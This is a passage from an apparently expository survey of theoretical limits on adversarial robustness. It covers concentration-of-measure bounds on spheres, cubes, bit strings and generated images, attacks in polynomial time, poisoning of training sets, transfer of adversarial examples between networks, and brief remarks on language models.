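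The original experiment also used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each small batch of training data. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) repeated the spheres task on the same architecture with and without it. Batch normalisation made training less stable and the network slightly less accurate, so it may have contributed to the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found.

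Other researchers used the spheres to test ways of building robust classifiers. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) starts with a classifier that has error rate δ and modifies it so that at most a fraction η of points have an error within some distance. On the spheres, the guaranteed distance is smaller than the best possible by a factor of order ln(η/δ)/(η − 2δ). For δ = 1% and η = 10%, this factor is about 29, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is weak when the original classifier is very accurate.

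Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, had more success because their method relies on distances between random points being predictable in high dimensions. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and one from each are about 1.64 apart. Linking every pair closer than 1.49 therefore connects all the inner points to one another and leaves each outer point isolated. A new point joins the cluster if it is on the inner sphere and stays isolated if it is on the outer one, and moving it by up to 0.0375 almost never changes this.

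The researchers prove that a feature computed from these links separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of training data. Its failure rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension, which is how it avoids the limit on mean distance. The simpler method of copying the label of the nearest training point fails badly on the same data because an outer point is usually closer to the inner training points than to the other outer ones.

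## Extending the argument to other data distributions

The sphere theorem depends on Lévy's inequality, which says that spherical caps expand least among sets of equal measure. For most distributions, nobody knows which sets expand least. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the argument works without this knowledge, as long as the concentration function is small at short distances.

### A theorem for any concentrated space

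Let α be the concentration function of the data under the chosen distance, and let δ be a classifier's error rate. The theorem has two parts:

1. If δ is greater than α(ε₁), more than half of all inputs have an error within ε₁.
2. If α(ε₂) is also at most γ, then all but a share γ of inputs have an error within ε₁ + ε₂.

The proof is the earlier argument about expanding a small set twice, applied to the set of errors. It works equally well for the set of points where two classifiers disagree.

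The theorem depends on the error rate δ only through the condition that δ exceeds α(ε₁). A perfect classifier never meets this condition, so this theorem does not limit it, although others do. In high dimensions, a very small error rate is enough to meet the condition. On the sphere in 100 dimensions, an error rate of 2 in a million guarantees that most points are within half a radian (29°) of an error. In 3,072 dimensions, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁶⁷ gives the same guarantee.

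For a Lévy family with constants k₁ and k₂, the distance that covers all but a share γ of inputs is just over

√(ln(k₁/δ)/(k₂d)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂d)).

The formula printed in the paper puts both logarithms under one square root, which gives a shorter distance than the proof supports. For standard Gaussian data with δ and γ both 1%, the printed formula gives a distance of 3.96, but an error set that is a half-space has to expand by 4.65 to reach 99% of points.

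A companion theorem shows that the average distance to an error is at most (1 − δ)ε₁ plus the total area under the curve of α. For a 1% error rate on the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, this bound is 0.061, compared with 0.042 for the exact worst case, in which the errors form a cap. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that where isoperimetric theorems exist, they give better constants.

### Gaussian data with uneven spread

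The Gaussian results so far assumed the same spread in every direction. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, removed this assumption. For Euclidean distance, their inequality becomes

share of points with an error within ε ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + ε/s),

where s is the largest standard deviation in any direction. The worst error set is a half-space at the end of that widest direction.

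The guarantee of nearby errors can fail when the data vary much more in one direction than in the others. Suppose that 3,071 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 20. The root-mean-square length of a data point is then 59. If the classifier errs on the lowest 1% of values in the wide direction, the median point is 46.5 from the nearest error, or 79% of that length. If all directions had the same standard deviation, the distance would be 4.2% of the root-mean-square length. Nearby errors are therefore guaranteed only when the widest direction accounts for a small part of the total variance, and a large number of coordinates does not ensure this.

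### Bits and other independent coordinates

Diochnos and colleagues worked out the case of random bit strings under Hamming distance. Harper's theorem identifies the worst error sets as Hamming balls, such as all strings with at most a certain number of ones. The number of ones in a string of d fair bits has a standard deviation of √d/2. In a large string, going from an error rate of δ to a share 1 − γ of strings with an error nearby therefore takes about

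√d · (|Φ⁻¹(δ)| + |Φ⁻¹(γ)|)/2

flips. This is half the Gaussian distance, multiplied by √d.

For a classifier with a 1% error rate on d-bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues found that 1.17√d bit flips are enough to reach a misclassified string from half of all strings, and 2.34√d are enough from 99% of them. They confirmed these constants by direct calculation for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits. Their simpler bounds, which hold for any length, are 1.52√d and 3.04√d.

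With 10,000 bits, √d is 100. The worst error set consists of the strings with fewer than about 4,884 ones, while a typical string has 5,000. Half of all strings are within 117 flips of an error and 99% are within 234. Two random strings differ in about 5,000 places, so 234 flips are less than 5% of the typical distance.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this to any independent coordinates by applying Talagrand's inequality to the error set. All but a share γ of inputs have an error within

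√(d · ln(1/(δγ)))

changes. For 10,000 coordinates, a 1% error rate and 99% coverage, this is 304 changes. The average input is at most 152 changes from an error. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of such inputs, the same numbers limit the distance to a disagreement.

Papers describe these distances as O(√n), where n is the number of coordinates and O means "at most a constant multiple of". The number of changes grows with n, but as a share of the coordinates it shrinks. Under the same 1% and 99% conditions, the number is 30 for 100 coordinates (30%), 304 for 10,000 (3%) and about 3,035 for a million (0.3%). Papers that divide all distances by n, the largest possible Hamming distance, write the same result as O(1/√n).

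Whether 3% counts as small also depends on the data. Hamming distance places no limit on how much each coordinate changes. In a greyscale picture of 100×100 pixels, 304 grey pixels could turn black, and the specks would be easy to see.

### Replacing isoperimetry with a transport cost

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result from a condition on how far probability mass must move to rearrange the data distribution. This result, which Dohmatob calls the strong "no free lunch" theorem, applies to one class of data at a time.

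The condition compares the class distribution with every other distribution. The transport distance between two distributions is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move, under the best plan, to turn one into the other. Relative entropy measures how different the probabilities are, regardless of distance. If the second distribution keeps only the points in a set of measure q, the relative entropy is ln(1/q). Talagrand's transport-cost inequality holds with noise level σ if, for every second distribution,

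transport distance ≤ σ · √(2 × relative entropy).

The proof, which goes back to Katalin Marton, takes four steps.

1. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to some other class, and let δ be its measure within the true class. Keeping only the points in B gives a distribution at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)) from the full class distribution.
2. Let R be the set of points more than ε from B, and let r be its measure. Keeping only the points in R gives a distribution at most σ√(2 ln(1/r)) from the full one.
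3. One can turn the first of these restricted distributions into the second by going through the full distribution, so the transport distance between them is at most the sum of the two limits.
4. Every point of R is more than ε from every point of B, so the transport distance is also at least ε.

Combining the last two steps and solving for r gives

r ≤ exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/δ)))² / (2σ²))

when ε is at least σ√(2 ln(1/δ)). This r is the share of the class on which the classifier is robust at distance ε. For a 1% error rate and σ = 1, the bound puts half of the class within 4.21 of an error and 99% within 6.07. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives 2.33 and 4.65.

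This theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, so if the classes are close together, the altered input's new label may be correct.

The transport condition admits many distributions, and a known value of σ goes with each.

| Distribution of a class | Noise level σ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Largest standard deviation in any direction |
| Density whose negative logarithm has curvature of at least 1/s² in every direction | s |
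| The same density, reweighted by a factor that varies at most c-fold | cs |
| Uniform on a sphere of radius r in d dimensions | r/√(d − 2) |
| Uniform on the unit cube | 0.40 |
| Output of a generator that takes standard Gaussian numbers and stretches distances at most L-fold | L |

For the inner sphere in 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, Dohmatob's theorem implies that the mean distance to the nearest error is at most 0.19. Gilmer and colleagues give a tighter limit of 0.10. The two limits are of the same order, and Dohmatob's argument also covers curved surfaces with no symmetry.

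Some simple distributions fail the condition. If a class consists of two distant clusters, σ is very large or does not exist. Random bits also fail, because moving a small share q of probability from 0 to 1 gives a transport distance of √q, but the square root of the relative entropy is only of order q, so no σ works for every q. The product-space theorem is therefore not a special case of this one.

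A corollary in Dohmatob's paper extends the theorem to the maximum distance and concludes that changing every coordinate by an amount of order σ/√d is enough. This cannot be right, because if a classifier of standard Gaussian data errs only when the first coordinate is below −2.33, the median point needs a change of 2.33 in that coordinate for any d. Prescott and colleagues proved that half-spaces of this kind are the worst case. Dohmatob also trained a digit classifier to 98% accuracy and found that its accuracy collapsed once attacks could change each pixel enough. Dohmatob took this as a sign that the theorem may apply to real data, but any network that lacks robustness would behave the same way.

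Assumptions of this type are still common in newer theory. Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 "law of robustness" is a theorem about how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy data. The theorem needs an isoperimetric assumption about the data, and an appendix to *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why.

### Finding the errors that exist

A nearby error is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can find it. A string of 10,000 bits has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ neighbours within 234 flips, far too many to check. Many cryptographic systems are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation, and a classifier might be safe for the same reason.

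In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) ruled out computational hardness as a defense for inputs with independent coordinates under Hamming distance. They adapted a method for rigging coin-tossing protocols into an attack that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If the error rate stays constant as d grows, the attack reaches an error from almost every input by changing on the order of √d coordinates. It does not work for error rates that shrink as fast as 1/√d.

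*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed that restriction. Its algorithm needs on the order of √(d · ln(1/(δγ))) changes, which matches the existence theorem up to a constant. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/δ and 1/γ, so the algorithm can handle error rates such as 1/d.

The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the finished input will be an error if the remaining coordinates are random. If a different value for the current coordinate would raise that chance by a large enough factor, the algorithm makes the change.

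To make these estimates, the algorithm has to test inputs that are far from the original. Etesami and colleagues proved that no efficient method can avoid this if it can only check whether each input is an error. Attacks such as PGD get more information from the network's gradients.

An attacker looking for a classifier's errors must be able to look up the true label of any input, which is rarely possible. Finding a disagreement between two classifiers is easier, since the attacker can run both and compare their answers. The attacker still needs a source of random inputs from the data distribution.

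Outside product spaces, computational hardness can protect a classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start from any problem with a vulnerable classifier and attach a short digital signature to every input. The new classifier reports tampering if the signature is invalid and otherwise gives the old classifier's label. An attacker who alters the input therefore has to forge a matching signature. Nearby errors still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible signature, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot find them under standard cryptographic assumptions.

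The attacker might also try to replace the key that verifies the signature. The construction prevents this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so replacing it takes too many changes. A second theorem covers classifiers that must always answer and cannot report tampering. For one such problem with two labels, polynomial-time attacks almost never succeed, while attacks with unlimited computing time succeed about half the time.

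These results do not contradict the attacks on product spaces, because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Garg, Jha and colleagues also proved a converse, that this kind of protection requires computational hardness. If a classifier is safer against polynomial-time attackers than against unlimited ones, and its data can be sampled efficiently, then there must be problems whose typical instances have solutions that no efficient algorithm can find. It is still unknown whether such protection is possible for a natural task such as image recognition, since ordinary photographs have no signature for a classifier to check.

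### Changing the training set

The product-space inequality also applies to training sets, with each of the m labelled examples as one coordinate. Suppose a learning algorithm is deterministic and, with probability δ over the draw of its training set, produces a classifier that mislabels a particular test input. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that an attacker can raise this probability to 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m · ln(1/(δγ))) examples with other correctly labelled ones. With a million examples, replacing 3,035 raises the probability from 1% to 99%. The same holds for any other outcome that the training set determines. In this first version of the attack, the attacker must see the whole training set in advance. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found a polynomial-time version that handles the examples one by one as they arrive, and Etesami and colleagues extended it to outcomes with much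 smaller initial probabilities. Known defences against corrupted training data limit the classifier's overall error rate, but a classifier with a low error rate can still mislabel the chosen input. The independence assumption is also more plausible here than within a single image, because standard learning theory already assumes that training examples are independent.

### Text and language models

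In text and images, the coordinates are far from independent. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and most words depend on the words before them. Diochnos and colleagues say that their results do not cover images or voices. Estimates by Prescott and colleagues suggest that image collections are not concentrated enough to explain why networks fail.

Dependence between words can break the bound. Suppose that half of a collection of 10,000-word documents is in English and half in Finnish. The Finnish documents have measure one half, so if the words were independent, 99% of all documents would be within 230 word changes of a Finnish one. But turning an English document into a Finnish one means changing nearly every word, so if two classifiers disagree only on Finnish documents, the English ones are far from any disagreement.

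No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the Lévy-family or product-space bounds to language models. Some recent theorems do use Hamming distance between sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that these models process. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves one for certain transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These transformers give almost the same output probabilities for two sequences that have the same length and last token and differ in a small enough share of their tokens.

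Combined with the product-space bound, this implies that a transformer gives nearly the same output for almost all long sequences of independent random tokens that share the same last token. Consider the probability it gives to one possible next token. At least half of the sequences have a probability at or below the median, and at least half have one at or above it. Nearly every sequence can be moved into either group by changing a small share of its tokens, so its own probability must be close to the median. Two such transformers can disagree on 1% of these sequences only if at least one of the transformers is almost tied between two answers. Useful language models respond very differently to different texts, which is another sign that independent tokens are a poor model of language.

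*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a guarantee against changed tokens. The method hides each token with probability β and averages a score between 0 and 1 over many random maskings. If an attacker changes k tokens, a masking hides all of them with probability βᵏ, in which case the change has no effect. The average score can therefore fall by at most 1 − βᵏ. With β = 0.9 and an original average of 0.99, the score stays above one half for up to 6 changed tokens. This is consistent with the product-space bound, which allows 304 changes in a sequence of 10,000 tokens.

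An extension by Etesami and colleagues to sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones comes closest to fitting text. An attacker watches the sequence as it forms and can replace any item, and later items then depend on the altered sequence. With on the order of √(d · ln(1/(δγ))) replacements, the attacker can raise the probability of any chosen outcome from δ to 1 − γ. Etesami and colleagues apply this to coin-tossing protocols, but the setting also fits a language model that writes one token at a time. The theorem limits only the number of replacements. The model writes everything after each replacement afresh, so the finished text may have little in common with what it would otherwise have written. The result therefore does not show that a typical text has an error or a disagreement nearby.

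## Bounds that hold even for classifiers without errors

A second family of theorems limits even a perfect classifier, which has no errors and so is not limited by theorems that expand a small error set. These theorems expand the set of inputs outside a class, meaning all those to which the classifier gives another label, right or wrong. If the class fills at most half of the space, this set fills at least half, and nearly all of the class lies within a short distance of it. Only one class can fill more than half of the space, so the argument applies to all the others.

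The conclusion is weaker, because the nearby change of label may be correct if the true classes lie close together.

### The sphere theorem

Shafahi and colleagues begin with data on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Let V_c be the highest density that class c reaches anywhere, divided by the density of the uniform distribution. Suppose the classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere, and draw a random point x from class c. With probability at least

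1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels x or gives a different label to some point within an angle ε of x. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let R be the region labelled c. It covers at most half of the sphere, so the rest covers at least half.
2. By Lévy's inequality, the ε-expansion of the rest covers at least as much as the ε-expansion of a hemisphere, which leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
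3. A point of class c is safe only if it lies in R and no point within ε has another label. All the safe points are therefore in the part left out.
4. The probability that x lands in any given set is at most V_c times that set's share of the sphere. Applying this to the safe points gives the bound.

With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05 (2.9°), points that the classifier labels c and that have no label change within 2.9° make up at most 1.35% of the sphere. If the class is uniform over the whole sphere, V_c is 1, and at least 98.7% of its points are misclassified or have a label change within 2.9°. At least half of the class is misclassified in this case, because the classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere. If there are instead two classes, each uniform on its own hemisphere, V_c is 2, and at least 97.3% of points have a label change within 2.9° even with a perfect classifier.

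If the density peaks at 100 times the uniform density, the formula subtracts 135% from 100% and guarantees nothing. This is partly because the second step uses an approximation. The exact share left out is 0.28%, which would still give a guarantee of 72%, and the exact version guarantees nothing only when the peak reaches about 360 times the uniform density. Increasing the angle ε from 0.050 to 0.074 also restores the 98.7% guarantee for a peak of 100 times the uniform density.

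A larger angle ε does not solve the problem when V_c grows exponentially with d. In 3,072 dimensions, a class that lies entirely within 45° of the north pole has a V_c above 10⁴⁶², and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 48°. A better proof could not lower this threshold below 45°, because a classifier that assigns the whole northern hemisphere to that class leaves every point in the class at least 45° from a different label.

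### The cube theorem and its misprint

Images lie in a cube, where the uniform density is 1. Let U_c be the highest density that class c reaches. By the cube inequality, expanding a set of volume at least one half by a Euclidean distance ε leaves out at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε). For positive z, 1 − Φ(z) is less than exp(−z²/2)/(√(2π)z), and setting z = √(2π)ε turns this into exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere. A random image from class c is therefore misclassified or has a label change within ε with probability at least

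1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected in 2026. The error seems to come from the appendix, where the formula for the tail of the bell curve lacks a factor of ½ in the exponent. The published bound is too strong to be true. At ε = 2, it implies that expanding any half of the cube leaves out at most 1 point in a trillion, but expanding the half whose coordinates average at most ½ leaves out about 2 in a trillion.

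Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly and the classifier is perfect, so that U_c is 2. Then at least 98.6% of images are within a distance of 1 of a point with a different label. A distance of 1 is 4.4% of the typical distance between random points in 3,072 dimensions, and 0.6% in 150,528 dimensions.

The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the density ceiling U_c. If a class is uniform over a smaller cube, in which each of the 3,072 values covers half of its possible range, U_c is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between random points. Here too, a classifier can actually be robust. If one class has all its values below ½ and the other has all of them above ½, a classifier that checks whether the average is above ½ makes no errors, and a typical image is about 13.9 from the boundary.

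The concentric spheres are an extreme case because each sphere has no volume in the surrounding 500 dimensions, so its density is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to such data, which gives the data some thickness and makes the density finite. The density would still be enormous if the data were thin in thousands of directions. They also point out that adding pixels does not necessarily make the limit stricter, because U_c can rise fast enough to cancel the gain, as it does for artificially enlarged MNIST digits.

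A companion theorem needs much less than a density ceiling. It assumes only that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class and that the region where the class can occur has a volume of at least ½ · exp(−πε²), which is about 10⁻¹³⁷ for ε = 10. The theorem guarantees that at least one image in the class has a label change nearby, but it doesn't show how common such images are.

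### Small changes everywhere, or large changes in a few places

The same formula holds for the maximum distance but gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, the classifier is perfect, and each pixel value can change by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Computed with Φ directly instead of the looser exponential formula, the bound guarantees a label change for only 6.3% of images. No proof could guarantee much more, because almost exactly 6.3% of images are vulnerable when the classifier checks only whether one particular pixel value is above ½. The vulnerable images are those with that value within 0.031 of ½.

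The guarantee is stronger when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, at least one must occupy no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that class's images are spread evenly over its region and the classifier labels them all correctly, at least 23% of them are within 8 steps of a point that the classifier labels differently.

The sparse theorem limits how many values change, and not by how much. It uses Talagrand's inequality for the Hamming distance. A random image from class c is misclassified, or gets a new label after at most m of its values change, with probability at least

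1 − 2U_c · exp(−m²/d).

The factor of 2 appears because Talagrand's bound divides by the measure of the starting set, which is at least one half here. For two evenly spread classes and a perfect classifier, changing 136 of 3,072 values (4.4%) is enough for 99% of images. With 150,528 values, changing 950 (0.6%) is enough.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid the density ceiling by counting every possible digital image once. For any classifier of 224×224 colour images, and any class that contains at most half of them, fewer than 1% of the images in the class keep their label under every change of up to 633 values. With 8 bits per value, the corresponding Euclidean distance is at most 6.3, or 4% of the typical distance between random images. They also prove that no general theorem could do much better. Their example is a classifier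 that adds up all the values and separates dark images from bright ones. At least half of the images in its dark class keep their label after any change to 46 values.

The title overstates the theorem. Small classes are as vulnerable as large ones under the theorem because a high-dimensional region has nearly all of its volume just inside its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.15% of its radius. But photographs may not be spread evenly through the region that a classifier assigns to their class. If they are deep inside it, the theorem still holds for the other images in the region, most of which look like static, but it does not limit how robust the classifier can be on the photographs.

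### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues replace the density ceiling with the assumption that a smooth generator G turns a list of k independent standard normal numbers into an image. In the simplest version of this assumption, moving the list by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some fixed L. The images can form a thin sheet with no volume in the cube.

Let f be any classifier, and let p_i be the probability that f assigns label i to a generated image. The aim is to find how many images have a label change within distance η.

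1. The lists whose images get some label other than i have measure 1 − p_i. Write this as Φ(a_i).
2. By the Gaussian inequality, the expansion of this set by η/L has measure at least Φ(a_i + η/L).
3. The newly covered lists have measure at least Φ(a_i + η/L) − Φ(a_i). Each of them produces an image with label i and is within η/L of a list whose image has another label.
4. The generator stretches distances at most L-fold, so the two images are at most η apart. Adding up over the labels gives

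share of images with a label change within η ≥ Σ [Φ(a_i + η/L) − Φ(a_i)].

If no label has more than half of the images, this sum is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)). For η = 2L, that is 1 − 1.25 × 0.135, or 83%, which the paper gives as a probability above 0.8. At the same η, the original sum gives a stronger bound of 95% for two equally common labels and 99.5% for ten. More labels mean more boundaries, so the upper bound on the median image's distance to a boundary falls from 0.67L with two labels to 0.36L with ten and 0.20L with a thousand.

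Whether 2L is a small distance depends on k. Suppose the images are scaled so that their typical length is √k, the same as for the lists. If L is 1, then 2L is 20% of an image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. A conference reviewer of Fawzi and colleagues' paper noted that enlarging the generated images makes L grow in proportion. The scaling removes that effect, so extra pixels alone do not change these percentages.

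The bound is exact when the generator multiplies every distance by exactly L and each boundary is flat in the space of lists. A classifier with a more broken-up pattern of labels is more vulnerable. Suppose two labels alternate over that space like the squares of a chessboard, with sides of length 1 and k = 100. Then at least 99.4% of lists are within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% for a single flat boundary through the centre.

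This argument considers only altered images that the generator could produce. Attackers have no such restriction, but any classifier can be changed so that removing the restriction at most halves the distance to the nearest label change. The changed classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image the generator can produce. If an altered image x′ gets a new label, so does its replacement, which is at most twice as far from the original x as x′ is, because the replacement is at least as close to x′ as x is.

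### How far trained networks fall short of the limit

To compare real classifiers with the bound, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then searched for the nearest label change from each generated image. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of an image or list.

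| Where the search looks | SVHN limit | SVHN, three networks | CIFAR-10 limit | CIFAR-10, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of random numbers | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| Images from the generator | 36% | 3.1–3.3% | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |
| All images | 36% | 0.39–1.4% | 10% | 0.02–0.20% |

In the space of lists, the best networks are within a factor of about 2.5 of the limit on SVHN and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Among generated images, the gap is more than tenfold on both datasets. When the search can use any image, the most robust CIFAR-10 network, which was adversarially trained and has an ordinary error rate of 16%, changes its label at a distance 50 times smaller than the limit.

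These gaps may overstate the room for improvement, because the bound assumes that the generator stretches every move by nearly the worst amount. The limits in image space are also estimates, because they rely on a search for the generator's greatest stretching around each of 100 random inputs, and a search can miss the worst case. Still, a limit of 10% cannot explain why an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changes its label after a move of 0.02%. Most of that weakness must come from the network or from features of the data that the bound leaves out.

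### What the bound implies about natural images

Fawzi and colleagues also infer from their theorem that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large k, because every classifier of such images, including a person, would be fragile. For example, if there are ten equally common classes and half of all images keep their human label under any change of up to 10% of their length, then L must be at least 2.8 for k = 100 and 28 for k = 10,000. Current generators with k = 100 are consistent with this bound because their values of L are fairly large. The researchers suggest that good models of natural images should have few random inputs or allow abrupt jumps.

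The paper's conference reviewer explained the fragility differently. A generator that moves smoothly between two people's faces must also produce faces halfway between them, which even a person could not assign to either. A small change can switch which person such a face is assigned to, but no such faces occur in the real data. The reviewer therefore doubted that the theorem has much to do with why neural networks fail on real photographs. This is a strong objection to treating generated images as a stand-in for photographs, but the theorem still holds for every classifier of the generated images.

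Using a separate generator for each class removes the in-between images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound for this case, but the bound again requires some initial errors. If a perturbation of size L is allowed and the classifier errs on 5% of each class, its robust accuracy is at most about 74%. For a perfect classifier, the bound gives no limit. So label changes were unavoidable in the first theorem because of the smooth path from one class to another. On generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet images, Zhang and colleagues also found a large gap between their limit and the robustness of the best trained networks.

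Newer generators, such as diffusion models, can also satisfy the smoothness assumption. A diffusion model adds fresh noise at each step, so its first list of random numbers does not determine the image. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) therefore treats the first list and all the later noise as one long Gaussian list. The extra length does not weaken the bound because the Gaussian inequality does not depend on dimension. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) proves an approximate form of concentration for images from such models. How close an image must be to a change of label still depends on how much the model stretches distances.

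### One perturbation that changes two labels

Now let f and g be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of generated images. Fawzi and colleagues prove that most images have a single small perturbation that changes both labels. If each label's share of the images under f is at most ½ − δ, the share of images with such a perturbation of size at most η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ.

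For each label i, the proof instead expands the set of lists whose images get label i from neither classifier. This set has measure at least one half, so expanding it by η/L covers most of the remaining lists. If both classifiers give an image label i and its list lies in the expansion, a move of at most η changes the image to one that gets label i from neither. The proof must subtract the images that get label i from only one classifier, which add up to at most 2δ over all labels. With δ = 1% and η = 2L, the guarantee is 81%.

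This is compatible with the theorem that nearly every input has a disagreement nearby, because the two theorems describe different points in the same neighbourhood. When δ is exactly 1%, at least 99% of images have a disagreement within 4.65L, and at least 98% have a perturbation no larger than 4.65L that changes both labels. So at least 97% of images have both.

For the two linear classifiers with boundaries 1.8° apart, the nearest disagreement is very close to the nearest point where both labels have changed. The median input is 0.66 from the former and about 0.69 from the latter.

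Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million weakens the guarantee for disagreements, because it roughly doubles the distance within which the median image is guaranteed to have one. The same reduction slightly strengthens the guarantee for shared label changes within 2L, from 81% to 83%. A perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels need not give them the same wrong answer. With two labels, the classifiers must agree again after both change, but with more labels they may switch to different ones.

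### Transfer between trained networks

An attack transfers when an image altered to fool one network also fools another that the attacker did not use. Fawzi and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for transfer. However, it shows only that a shared perturbation exists, and an attack on one network may find a different perturbation.

How often an attack transfers depends heavily on the method. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred published attacks, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and changes of up to 16 brightness steps per value. Wang, Ge and colleagues made the altered images with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other networks. The table shows how often each network was wrong. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

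| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM: repeated gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM: the same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF: seeks errors that survive further small changes | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS: averages over many altered copies of the image | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

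After the simplest attack (first row), ResNet-50 is wrong and ViT is right on at least 92.1% of images, so the two networks disagree. After the strongest attack (last row), both are wrong on at least 90.4%. Both attacks start from the same photographs, so at least 82.5% of these have both a disagreement and a shared error within 16 steps.

The result fits the theorem but is not strong evidence for it. Changing all 150,528 values by 16 steps moves an image a Euclidean distance of 24, about 15% of the typical distance between random points in the cube. The search also used the maximum distance, under which the cube has essentially no concentration.

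Sparse changes show a similar pattern. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that alters about 2% of an image. Its altered images transfer moderately well between related convolutional networks but less well between convolutional networks and transformers.

Another explanation for transfer relies on what networks learn rather than geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that small changes can reverse. Different networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so an attack that reverses one pattern fools all the networks that use it.

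*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) supports this with a case where transfer fails. The researchers marked handwritten digits with two central pixels whose product reveals the class. A quadratic model can use the product, but a linear model cannot. Small changes fooled each model but did not transfer to the other. Fooling both at once required combining the two changes, so a shared perturbation existed even without transfer, which is compatible with the theorem.

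Attackers can also avoid transfer on purpose. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and concluded that some are quirks of a particular classifier and not properties of the data. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports a practical consequence for its method, which trains pairs of models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Searching for such inputs close to the training data worked in a two-dimensional example, but it was useless for deep networks on complex data because a tiny perturbation that makes two networks disagree is usually easy to find.

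Adversarial training seems to affect the two kinds of example differently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses a collection of networks to separate attacks that manipulate predictive patterns from those that exploit quirks. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks that exploit quirks very well, but they failed once the perturbations were large enough to alter the predictive patterns.

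## Whether real images meet the assumptions

The theorems about nearby errors and label changes assume that the data are spread out. One way to test this on real images is to look for a set that holds 1% of them and is far from most of the others. If such a set exists, no theorem can guarantee that every 1% error set is close to most images.

### A distant 1% of the digits

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed such a set for MNIST in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a version of their spheres paper. They used a half-space because the worst error sets on a sphere are the caps that half-spaces cut off. They pointed it in the direction in which the digits vary most, the top principal component, and placed its boundary so that 1% of the training digits were beyond it. The half-space also contained 1% of the separate test digits, and the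 average distance from a test digit to it was 6.59.

If digits filled the cube evenly, the average distance to any set holding 1% of them would be at most 0.93. The half-space is seven times as far away.

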